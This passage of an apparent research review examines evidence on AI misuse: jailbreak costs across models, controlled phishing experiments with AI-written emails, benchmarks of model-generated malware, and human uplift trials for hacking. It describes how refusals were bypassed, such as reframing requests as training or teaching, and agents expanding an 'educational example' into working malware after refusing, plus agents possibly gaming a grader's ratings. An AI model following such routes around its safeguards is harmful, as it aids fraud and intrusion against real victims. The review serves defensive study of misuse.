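where $C_i$ is the cost of jailbreaking model $i$ and $G$ is the set of models good enough for the task. Among the four models that FAR.AI tested, the minimum was $58, for Grok 4.5. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break wouldn't change it. Fixing Grok 4.5 would raise it only to $278, the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fixing both would raise it to more than $14,200.

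How much this matters depends on $G$, which is very large for phishing emails. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, performs about as well as GPT-5, and GPT-5 was good enough to write phishing emails for Reuters. A criminal who can't get a scam email from the newest Claude model therefore loses very little by using another model.

On the advanced exploits in ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% with its filters off. An attacker who has to use GLM-5.2 instead has a much less capable model, so strong safeguards on the best models provide real protection, at least until open-weight models catch up. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

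The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, applies similar reasoning in a draft system for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the most important score, from zero to three, measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other models and tools. A jailbreak that produces an ordinary phishing email would probably score zero. The forum says developers should still address jailbreaks that score zero, but through their usual policies.

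In practice, attackers who switch models need new accounts, may attract attention with each attempt, and sometimes give up. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race between an attacker's search for a vulnerable model and the chance of getting caught or losing patience. Safeguards on one chatbot can therefore stop impulsive or inexperienced people even when a determined criminal would find a way round them. The weakest-model argument also becomes dangerous if developers use it as an excuse. If every company decides its own safeguards are pointless while a rival's are weaker, the weakest safeguards will never improve.

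Open-weight models make it hard to raise the minimum level of protection at all. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct harmful request. Under three kinds of attack, it complied in 98% to 100% of cases in every domain, including cyber attacks. One of the attacks was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It took about 15 minutes to use and needed no changes.

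DeepSeek can add filters to its own service, but it can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. CAISI and FAR.AI attacked the open-weight models only through the text they sent, but a user with the weights can also alter the model itself to remove its refusals. CAISI therefore calls its results for such models a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious requests, but a criminal who downloads it and removes its refusals could expect it to comply with far more of them.

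## Field experiments with AI-written phishing emails

Several research groups have sent real people phishing emails, some written by AI and some by humans, and counted the clicks. These experiments test whether the emails fool anyone, which refusal tests can't show.

### How the experiments work

Researchers need approval before they start, because the experiments usually involve deceiving people. Some recruit volunteers, tell them part of the truth and explain the rest afterwards. Others build the experiment into an employer's existing phishing drills, so staff take part without giving consent. An ethics board, data protection officers or a staff council reviews the plan, depending on the country and the employer.

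A computer then randomly assigns each person to one kind of email, such as ordinary spam, a phishing email written by a human expert, or one written by a language model. Random assignment makes the groups about equally wary on average, so a large difference in clicks probably comes from the emails. Each recipient gets a unique, harmless link, as in the Reuters trial with 108 seniors. In these experiments, the link leads to a page that explains the study or offers safety advice.

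### The trial behind the 54% figure

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested four kinds of email on 101 people. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in February 2026. They used two models from 2024, GPT-4o to search the web for facts about each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails.

The volunteers came from university campuses and mailing lists, and each received a $5 gift card or had $5 donated to charity. They stated their affiliation and field of work, and the researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An ethics board approved the deception.

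| Kind of email | People | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, adapted from real spam | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Written by human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated, with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

(The counts are those that fit the published percentages. The intervals are Wilson intervals.)

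Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the control email and the others. The tie between the automated emails and the human experts' emails is much less certain. Each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between those two click rates has a margin of error of about 28 points, and the AI could have been much better or worse than the experts.

The control email also makes the AI look more impressive than it should. The researchers took it from spam in their own inboxes and toned down the text until email providers stopped blocking it. It advertised a research workshop that charged a fee. The AI emails were better written, made a more attractive offer and mentioned facts about the recipient, so the 42-point gap reflects all three advantages.

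The expert email is a better comparison. Everyone in that group got the same message, an invitation from a supposed researcher at a top university to join a project broad enough to suit almost any academic. It contained very little about the recipient, yet it did as well as emails that Claude tailored to each person. For these volunteers, a good cover story may have been enough without detailed personal facts. However, about 40% of people in the two AI groups said that the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

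A formatting mistake further complicates the comparison. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered the rest of the message. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference could be chance, but in a trial this small, such a mistake could easily change the result.

The 54% click rate for AI-written phishing comes from 14 people in this trial. They had agreed to receive emails related to their work and had given the researchers facts that helped GPT-4o find the right person online. A stranger emailing an office worker would have neither advantage. Emails written by human experts also had a 54% click rate, so comparing the AI result only with the 12% for spam makes the improvement look specific to AI when a skilled person could achieve it too.

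### What fluent writing adds

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the writing better in an experiment on 9,129 employees of a large American university, reported in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*. Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the victim's own organisation, usually one that an attacker has taken over. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions, and the researchers adjusted the professional's versions slightly so that sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation matched.

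| Subject of the email | Clicked, human-written | Clicked, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Eyewear for an upcoming solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Job offer from an unfamiliar colleague | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

Only the eclipse emails showed a clear difference between the two writers. Bethany and colleagues also mark the overall difference as statistically significant, but its t-value of 1.84 is just below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. Each writer produced only one email per subject, so GPT-4's success with the eclipse could be due to one lucky draft.

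An email's subject affected clicks far more than its author did. People were almost five times as likely to click on a request from their supervisor as on a job offer, whoever wrote it. An attacker would therefore gain more from access to a manager's account than from better-written emails.

GPT-4, already an old model, could match a professional, so fluent writing adds little for criminals who write well or can copy a good template. The experiment included no badly written emails, so it can't show how much fluent writing adds for criminals who write badly, the group that the Which? survey suggested would gain.

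Bethany and colleagues also found that 463 of the 1,052 people who followed the link (44%) entered data in the form behind it. The share was 50% for the supervisor emails and 23% for the job offers, so clicks on some kinds of phishing email can be more useful to an attacker than clicks on others.

### What personal facts add

The most informative study of personalisation is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The experiment was part of the university's compulsory phishing training, and employees couldn't opt out. The administration, the data protection officers and the elected staff council approved the experiment. A week before the first phishing email, employees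 received training material and a warning that a drill was coming.

The researchers started with only each person's email address. A program searched for the address on Google and downloaded the first five results. One small language model picked out the text about the person, and a second condensed it into a profile. A third chose the most suitable of twelve invented senders, such as a conference organiser, and a retrained copy of that third model wrote the email. The models were versions of Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and all ran on the researchers' own hardware. People checked the finished emails only to remove inappropriate content, which affected four emails.

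Czybik and colleagues report that 10.0% of the personalised AI emails led to a click, compared with 3.7% of generic emails written by GPT-4o and 4.1% of generic emails written by a person. They conclude that personalisation nearly triples the click rate.

That comparison is less fair than it looks. The search found public information about only 4,010 employees. The other 3,731 could receive only generic emails, and they made up most of the generic groups. They might click less on any email, for example because some of them rarely use their university accounts. Fortunately, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, which allows a comparison of similar people:

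| Email to people with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

(These rates are shares of delivered emails. The published 10.0% is a share of emails sent.)

The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 5.9%, so AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5). Compared with the generic AI email alone, the factor is 1.5, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance. The paper's more precise figure of 2.74 seems to include the emails that a person had tailored, which were far more successful.

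Even the factor of 1.8 may not be due entirely to personal facts, because the emails also differed in subject. The generic human email asked people to change a password, much like earlier drills at the university, and the generic AI email invited them to take part in a survey. The personalised emails mostly concerned conferences, seminars and collaborations. The American experiment showed that changing the subject alone can have an effect larger than a factor of 1.8. Sending some people a conference invitation with no personal facts would have separated the effect of the subject from that of the personal facts.

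More information about people didn't make the AI's emails more effective. The researchers divided people into three groups by the length of their profiles, and the click rate was 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones. Generic emails to people with long profiles had a click rate of 5.5%, so personalisation added almost nothing for that group.

Czybik and colleagues think the models paraphrased long profiles too freely and lost the details that make an email convincing. But the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a shorter one. That difference seems too small to explain why the click rate halved. People with long public profiles may instead be senior academics who ignore the dozens of unsolicited conference invitations they receive.

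A phishing expert on the research team did much better than the AI did with the same information. The expert spent five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing to each one, and 24 of the 99 who received an email clicked. Human-written emails also did better in Heiding's first trial, which used GPT-4 and is the subject of *Devising and Detecting Phishing*. Czybik and colleagues report that the highest click rates in that trial were 79% for human-written emails and 44% for AI-written ones.

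These results don't contradict the later tie between Claude and the experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a much stronger model than the ones that wrote the Braunschweig emails, and the experts it tied with wrote one email for a whole group. The experiment also doesn't support Czybik and colleagues' treatment of their expert's 24% as an upper limit for better models, since a strong model could well beat a person who has seven minutes.

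### Getting the facts right

A survey at Brigham Young University helps explain why personal facts sometimes fail. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 working adults in the United States and asked about their jobs. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of personalisation. The first level included only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project.

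The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. This produced 1,436 usable ratings.

| Level | Average rating out of 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2. Name and job title added | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3. Responsibilities added | 60.7 | 36.3% |
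| 4. Colleague and project added | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Francia and colleagues estimate that the odds of intending to click rose by 28% per level. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is a smaller effect than a rise of 28 percentage points. For example, a 32% chance is equivalent to odds of 0.47, and raising those odds by 28% gives 0.60, or a chance of about 38%. The steady rise per level also comes more from the statistical model than from the data, in which only the fourth level is clearly above the first.

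Participants said what they would do with an email they had just read was fake, and they risked nothing by choosing "open the link". They may act very differently on a busy morning, so the percentages don't predict real clicks. The differences between levels are still informative because everyone answered under the same conditions.

The written comments are perhaps more useful. In about two-thirds of the remarks on personal details, participants said the details made an email more convincing, and in a third they said the opposite, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant received an email about lesson plans, which were not part of their job. Others found the details plausible but would have expected such a request by phone or on Microsoft Teams. An attacker who finds someone's job title online often can't tell how that person's office communicates.

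Personalisation also changed what people said they would do with emails they didn't trust. Among the responses other than opening the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the first level of personalisation to 28% at the fourth, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, a security team would hear about fewer of the most targeted attacks.

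### What low cost adds

Criminals wrote spear phishing emails before chatbots existed, but the work was slow. At seven minutes per email, the Braunschweig expert would have needed about 386 hours to write to all 3,310 people in the personalised AI group. The models took about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor. Czybik and colleagues put the total cost of 4,010 emails at about $120, or $0.03 each. Web searches made up $20 of that total and computing the rest. The total excludes the cost of building and testing the software.

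Heiding and colleagues spent about $0.04 per email on commercial models. When two of them did the same research and writing by hand for four targets, it took an average of 34 minutes per target. Checking and correcting the AI's work took less than three minutes, and a fully automated email took almost no human time.

Refusals barely hindered any of these researchers. Most models refused Heiding's team only when the request mentioned phishing, and none refused to collect information about the targets. Czybik and colleagues report no refusals. Their instructions to the model that wrote the personalised emails never mentioned phishing, and GPT-4o wrote the generic email after they said it was for awareness training. Bethany's team asked GPT-4 for what looked like ordinary office emails. Francia and colleagues presented their request as a teaching exercise, and GPT-4o returned all but four of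 1,440 emails. They don't say whether those four were refusals.

Personalising an email costs the attacker about $0.03, while copying a generic one costs almost nothing. Based on the comparison of similar people at Braunschweig, personalising 100 emails would cost about $3 and produce between four and five extra clicks, at about $0.66 each. A criminal with an endless list of addresses might do just as well by sending more generic emails. But someone trying to break into a particular company has a limited number of employees to target, so the extra clicks are worth paying for.

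Heiding and colleagues built a simple economic model of when automated phishing pays. In slightly simplified form, the attacker's expected profit per email is

$$\text{profit} = m \times p \times q - c$$

where $m$ is the average gain from a successful fraud, $p$ is the click rate, $q$ is the chance that a click leads to a payment and $c$ is the cost of the email, including the attacker's time. They set $m$ at $136, from industry estimates. For an attacker on the global average wage, $c$ is about $0.09. Nobody has good data on $q$, so they borrowed rates from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. They also assumed that the software would take $16,120 worth of work to develop.

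The result depends heavily on the click rate of 54%. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with a rate of 10%, close to the Braunschweig result:

| Clicks that lead to a payment | Targets needed to break even, 54% click rate | Targets needed, 10% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,000 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 69,000 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | never breaks even |

Heiding and colleagues claim that AI can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, based on the same click rates from 101 volunteers. At a 10% click rate, automation would still save most of the labour, but an attacker would need many more targets to recover the cost of the software, and at the lowest conversion rate each email would lose money.

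### Why the click rates can't be ranked

The headline figures are 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 12% for GPT-4 and 10% for the small models at Braunschweig, but most of the differences could come from the choice of sender and subject rather than the model. GPT-4 got 21% when it wrote as the recipient's supervisor and 5% when it wrote as an unfamiliar colleague.

The recipients differed just as much. Heiding's volunteers expected emails about their interests, whereas the Braunschweig staff had just received a warning and instructions to delete anything suspicious. Click rates also vary between drills at the same university. In two earlier drills at Braunschweig in 2024, which used conventional human-written emails, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked. Czybik and colleagues also cite a study in which AI-written emails got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

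The studies also differ in how they delivered emails and counted clicks. The Braunschweig researchers had the university's spam filter let their emails through, and Bethany's emails also bypassed the filters, whereas Heiding's had to get past ordinary ones. When Czybik and colleagues tested the Braunschweig filter separately, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. Bethany and colleagues calculated their overall click rate of 11.5% from everyone who was sent an email. Only half of the recipients opened it, and 23% of those who did clicked.

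Comparing click rates within one experiment avoids most of these problems if the emails differ in only one respect. Bethany's comparison of authors comes closest to that. The fairest available estimate of the effect of personal facts is the factor of 1.8 from Braunschweig, where small models wrote the emails and staff had just been warned about phishing. None of the four studies used a model from 2026, and a current one would probably make fewer of the factual mistakes that revealed some emails as phishing.

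## Tests of whether generated malware works

A chatbot's answer to a request for malware has to get through several steps before it gives a criminal anything useful:

1. The model complies with the request.
2. The code fits the request. It isn't a harmless outline or a different program.
3. The code runs.
4. The running program has its intended effect, such as copying passwords.
5. Security software doesn't stop it.
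6. The user gets something they couldn't have got as easily without the model.

Refusal benchmarks measure compliance and sometimes whether the code fits the request. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) also ran the code, and in *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) submitted generated code to antivirus engines. Cato Networks showed that its password stealer worked as intended, but that was a single program. Meta and the research institute RAND have measured uplift, or how much a model improves what people can do, but for hacking rather than for writing malware.

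### JAWS-Bench

Saha and colleagues built a benchmark, JAWS-Bench, to test programming agents, which can create files, run commands and correct their own mistakes. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and allowed each agent up to 100 steps per task.

In 182 tasks, the agents started with an empty folder and a written request from RMCBench. In another 100, they started with a single malicious file that was missing a piece. In the last 180, they started with a malicious project of several files with one function removed. A version of a Mistral model without safeguards had written these multi-file projects.

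Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the agent had refused and, if not, whether its code could cause harm. Software then checked the harmful code for syntax errors. Finally, a separate agent that couldn't edit the files worked out how to start the program and ran it in a Docker container, an isolated environment on the testers' computer. A program passed if it ran to the end without reporting an error.

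Each column of the table counts only the tasks that passed every earlier check:

| Starting position | Agent complied | Code was harmful | No syntax errors | Ran to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| One partly written file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Partly written project | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

(The paper's abstract gives about 75% and 32% for harmful and running code in the partly written projects.)

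When agents started with an empty folder and complied, nearly all the code they wrote was harmful, but less than half of it ran. Counting every compliant response as a working program would therefore have more than doubled the total.

As in RMCBench, wording made a big difference. GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 15% of requests with a giveaway term and 49% of those without one. The figures for o1 are 19% and 65%, but the paper's overall figure for o1 is 23%, which is too low for two groups of similar size. If the two group figures are right, the average rate of harmful code from an empty folder should be about 60% instead of 58%.

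The 4% result for partly written files is weak evidence about safeguards, because in about half of those runs the agent failed at least once to insert its code in the gap, and in about 11% it never succeeded. Agents did much better with whole projects, probably because they could tell from the surrounding files what the missing function had to do.

The 31% is weaker evidence of danger than the 27%, because a criminal who already has a nearly complete project needs much less help than one who starts with nothing. The 31% may also understate what the agents could do, because some of the original projects may have been broken before the agent started. Saha and colleagues checked those projects with code analysis and by hand, but they don't mention running them.

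The paper calls the programs that ran "deployable", but the test didn't check whether they had their intended effect. Ransomware that found no files to lock could pass by exiting normally. A working keylogger could fail because it is supposed to keep running until someone stops it. The researchers checked 50 of the decisions about whether a program ran and found no mistakes, so the error rate for those decisions is probably below 6%.

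### Why agents refused less than the same models alone

The researchers also sent the openly malicious requests directly to the seven models, without the agent software. On average, a model's attack success rate was 1.6 times as high when it worked as an agent. In the logs, a model often refused at first, and the agent software then automatically told it to continue. The model then started planning, decided it could write an educational example, and gradually expanded the example into a complete program.

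By contrast, GPT-4.1 fell from 34% alone to 15% as an agent, because it often stopped to ask questions that nobody was there to answer. A model's refusal rate in a chat window may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in a coding tool.

### RedCode-Gen and the antivirus engines

RedCode-Gen (2024), the part of RedCode about writing malware, has 160 prompts, 20 for each of eight categories such as ransomware and adware. Each prompt is an outline of a Python function with a description of the malicious behaviour the model should add. Models rarely refused requests in this form, even when they had refused similar requests in ordinary English.

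Guo and colleagues scored the answers in three ways. GPT-4 rated how completely the code matched the description, from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a complete answer. The researchers used a compiler to check whether the code ran, and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many companies' antivirus engines.

| Model, working as an agent | Refused | Accurate, according to GPT-4 | Flagged on VirusTotal |
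|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.3% | 66.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 72.5% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 1.3% | 79.4% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% |

The accuracy scores are probably too high. The agents received GPT-4's rating and could revise their code, so some may have learned to get higher ratings without writing better malware. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 46% to 75% with this feedback.

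The highest share of code flagged as malicious was 5.6%, or 9 of the 160 answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that there is a large gap in maliciousness between model-written code and human-written malware. To support that, they would need VirusTotal results for similar functions written by people, but their results table has none.

A low detection rate is also what an attacker wants. Antivirus engines recognise a lot of malware by its signature, a pattern taken from known samples, so a newly written function may match no signature even if it is dangerous. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) makes this point about a script from a real attack, and recommends tools that monitor what a program does. RedCode-Gen's result could mean that most of the code was harmless, that it was good at avoiding detection, or that it was new to the engines. To distinguish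 these, testers would have to run complete programs on a computer with current security software.

A model's own output is very weak evidence that malware evades detection. In a case described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*, AI agents generated reports of their tools getting past security software almost every time, but the security company Sophos found that the recorded test results didn't clearly support this.

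### Netskope's reliability tests

Netskope, a cloud security company, tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 could write code that detects when it is running in a virtual machine (a simulated computer). Analysts run suspicious programs in virtual machines, so malware may check for one and do nothing harmful if it finds it. According to *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered*, both models could write such checks, but not reliably enough to be useful to an attacker.

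A script succeeded if it didn't crash and correctly identified the computer as virtual or real. ThreatCluster's *LLM-generated malware is improving, but don't expect autonomous attacks tomorrow* gives the results of 20 attempts in each setting:

| Where the script ran | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| VMware virtual machine | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Amazon virtual desktop | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
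| Ordinary physical computer | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The models' scripts could hardly tell a physical computer from Amazon's virtual desktop. They had a 90% success rate on the physical computer, but their results across both were close to those of a script that always answered "real computer", which would score 100% on the physical computer and 0% on the virtual desktop.

TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats* reports that GPT-5 wrote much more reliable code in preliminary tests. But its safeguards also changed the output into non-malicious alternatives, so a newer model can be less useful to criminals even when it is better at programming.

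### Meta's trial with 62 employees

In a 2024 trial for *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta measured whether Llama 3 405B, its largest model at the time, made people better at hacking. The participants were 62 Meta employees who volunteered. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the other half had technical jobs but no security expertise.

Each participant spent an hour attacking a practice target from the training site Hack The Box without a language model, though they could use search engines. They then spent an hour on a different target of similar difficulty and were encouraged to use Llama 3. Meta counted how many phases of the attack they completed, from exploring the network and finding a weakness to exploiting it and gaining administrator rights.

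Novices using Llama 3 completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase, while experts using it completed 6% fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either target.

Everyone used Llama 3 second, so the trial can't separate the model's help from the effect of an hour of practice, and novices might have improved without the model. The trial could also have missed a benefit because some participants were short of time in the second hour, and some didn't want to interrupt the model's long answers because they thought the observers needed complete ones. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect in 2024, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

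### RAND's trial and its follow-up

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND avoided order effects by assigning participants at random. Half could use AI tools, with models that included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All participants attempted three multi-stage attacks on practice systems.

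On the easiest attack, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI, compared with 5 points higher for participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of AI's estimated effects were not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect modest ones. Even if all 157 participants had been novices, the margin of error on the difference between the half with AI and the half without it could have been as large as 16 points.

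AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to keep going. Safeguards slowed participants down but didn't stop them. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

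That is a large change, but the title slightly overstates the evidence because no novices took part in the follow-up. The researchers knew what a solution looked like and when a process had stalled. RAND also replaced older models with newer ones and chatbots with an agent at the same time, so it can't tell how much each change contributed. Still, a tool that needs so little guidance would probably help many of the people who failed the original trial.

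The evidence from a large hacking contest is less clear. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 teams without them, and that the advantage was greatest among lower-ranked teams. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams in the same contest. The teams also chose whether to use AI, and those that can set up an agent may already be better hackers.

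### How far the rise in cyber ability dates these results

The UK's AI Security Institute tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of cybersecurity task that a model can complete without help, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a length doubles every $d$ months, it grows in a year by a factor of

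$$2^{12/d}$$

which is about 2.8 for eight months and 5.9 for 4.7 months. Models released after February then exceeded the earlier projections.

The institute also runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and that only Claude Mythos Preview had done so before. In Meta's 2024 tests, Llama 3 made 85 attempts to attack a Windows server on its own and never exploited a weakness.

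Findings that a model couldn't do something are therefore the most out of date. Netskope's GPT-4 results and the failure of the novices in Meta's test don't reliably show what a current model can do. In JAWS-Bench, 27% of requests ended in a running program, and that rate is probably also too low for a current model that complies.

Developers have strengthened safeguards as well as capabilities, so a current chatbot might write better malware when it agrees to but agree less often. A time horizon can't show which effect is larger. The institute's simulations also differ from real attacks. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests on vulnerable, undefended systems are becoming too easy, and call for tests against people who can notice an attack and respond.

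### What chatbots add to malware that already exists

Criminals can already buy malware or copy it from public websites, so some people argue that a chatbot adds little. Others argue that a chatbot removes the need for skill and makes new variants easier to produce.

JAWS-Bench partly supports the sceptics, because its RMCBench requests are based on malware from GitHub. An agent that fulfils one may only be reproducing a program anyone could download. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* cites a similar objection to a 2024 claim that GPT-4 could exploit known security flaws, since the model may have been using exploits already public.

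In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN says she still finds example code from the internet in malware, sometimes with the original placeholder names. She can't always tell whether someone copied it by hand or got it from a model.

Sceptics can also cite a count by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that only 12 of 405 malware samples with links to AI (3%) had reached computers in real use. This would show that AI leaves the success rate unchanged only if a similar share of ordinary malware samples reaches computers in real use.

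The argument that AI helps unskilled attackers has become much stronger since 2025. These attackers used to depend on programs written by better programmers. Sperisen and colleagues say that Claude Code can now write and run such programs on demand. Downloaded malware may need changes before it works on a particular target, so an agent that can make those changes helps a beginner who can't. The two trials with people found little uplift, but both used models that are now out of date, mostly as chatbots rather than agents.

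The evidence that AI makes malware variants easier to produce is stronger than the evidence that the variants work. Kaye used to see tens of fraudulent apps in an advertising scam and now sees hundreds, many of which look mass-produced. In Gadget's *AI advances malware threat*, Sergey Lozhkin of Kaspersky says AI lets attackers develop and adapt their tools faster and at lower cost, though Kaspersky sells protection against those tools. *MalGEN* (2025) cites an earlier study in which about 38% of samples evaded antivirus software, and small changes by a language model were enough to make a substantial difference. A new variant is useful to a criminal if it evades signature detection, but much less useful if security software recognises what the program does.

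Much of the disagreement comes from considering different attackers. An experienced gang with its own programmers and suppliers mainly saves time, while a beginner may gain a new ability. None of these studies has measured that gain for malware by comparing how many beginners with and without a current agent can produce a program that works on a protected test computer.

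## Misuse seen in real accounts and attacks

Tests measure what a chatbot would do for a criminal, but learning what criminals actually ask for requires evidence of real use. Developers can search the conversations on their own servers for this evidence, and security firms can look for traces of AI in the emails and malware that reach victims.

### What developers and security firms can see

A developer's investigation often starts with an automated flag or a tip. WhatsApp, for example, gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a gang of scammers in Cambodia. When a developer bans the accounts, it sometimes publishes the case. Its investigators can see the user's exact requests and the model's answers or refusals, but they usually can't see what the user did next.

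OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) relies mainly on what scammers typed into ChatGPT for its evidence about victims and earnings, and those claims can be false. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the people behind a propaganda campaign asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. A scam worker who has to report results to a boss has a similar reason to exaggerate.

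Security firms can examine the email that reached the victim, but they can rarely tell from its text who or what wrote it. Lawrence Zelvin, head of the cyberfraud unit at the bank BMO, told Reuters that the bank blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees every month. He is convinced that criminals now use AI to run such campaigns, but the figure includes all phishing emails, not only those written with AI.

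Phishing emails that use an AI product's name as bait can be confused with emails written by AI. ITPro's *Fake ChatGPT billing email targets work and home users* describes a fake invoice for $23.80 that the security firm Cofense analysed. Microsoft also reported in the summer of 2026 that more attackers were borrowing the names of AI products, and one such campaign sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day. The criminals may have written these emails themselves.

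Some misuse is invisible to both groups. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer, and an account that never attracts suspicion stays out of the statistics. Stolen access also hides misuse. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties with Claude for a month, using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that this mixed the attacker's requests with the customers' ordinary traffic.

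### Ordinary requests from scam compounds

Criminal groups run large-scale online fraud from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. Three people who had been forced to work in these compounds told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write believable replies to victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo of Kenya, spent about four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border. He said ChatGPT was the AI tool that scammers used most.

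A worker in such a place might ask a chatbot to translate "I missed you today. How did your mother's appointment go?" into Portuguese, or ask how a gold trader would explain a three-day delay in paying a customer. A chatbot should help with both, because nearly everyone who makes such requests is honest. These requests don't belong in a refusal test, and a chatbot would lose points for declining them in an over-refusal test. So a chatbot could refuse every request in GuardPhish and still do much of the work that Okindo described.

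OpenAI's investigations support what the workers described. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, used to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. Later that year, *Scam operations* (2025) reported bans on networks that had probably started in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, with translation again one of the uses.

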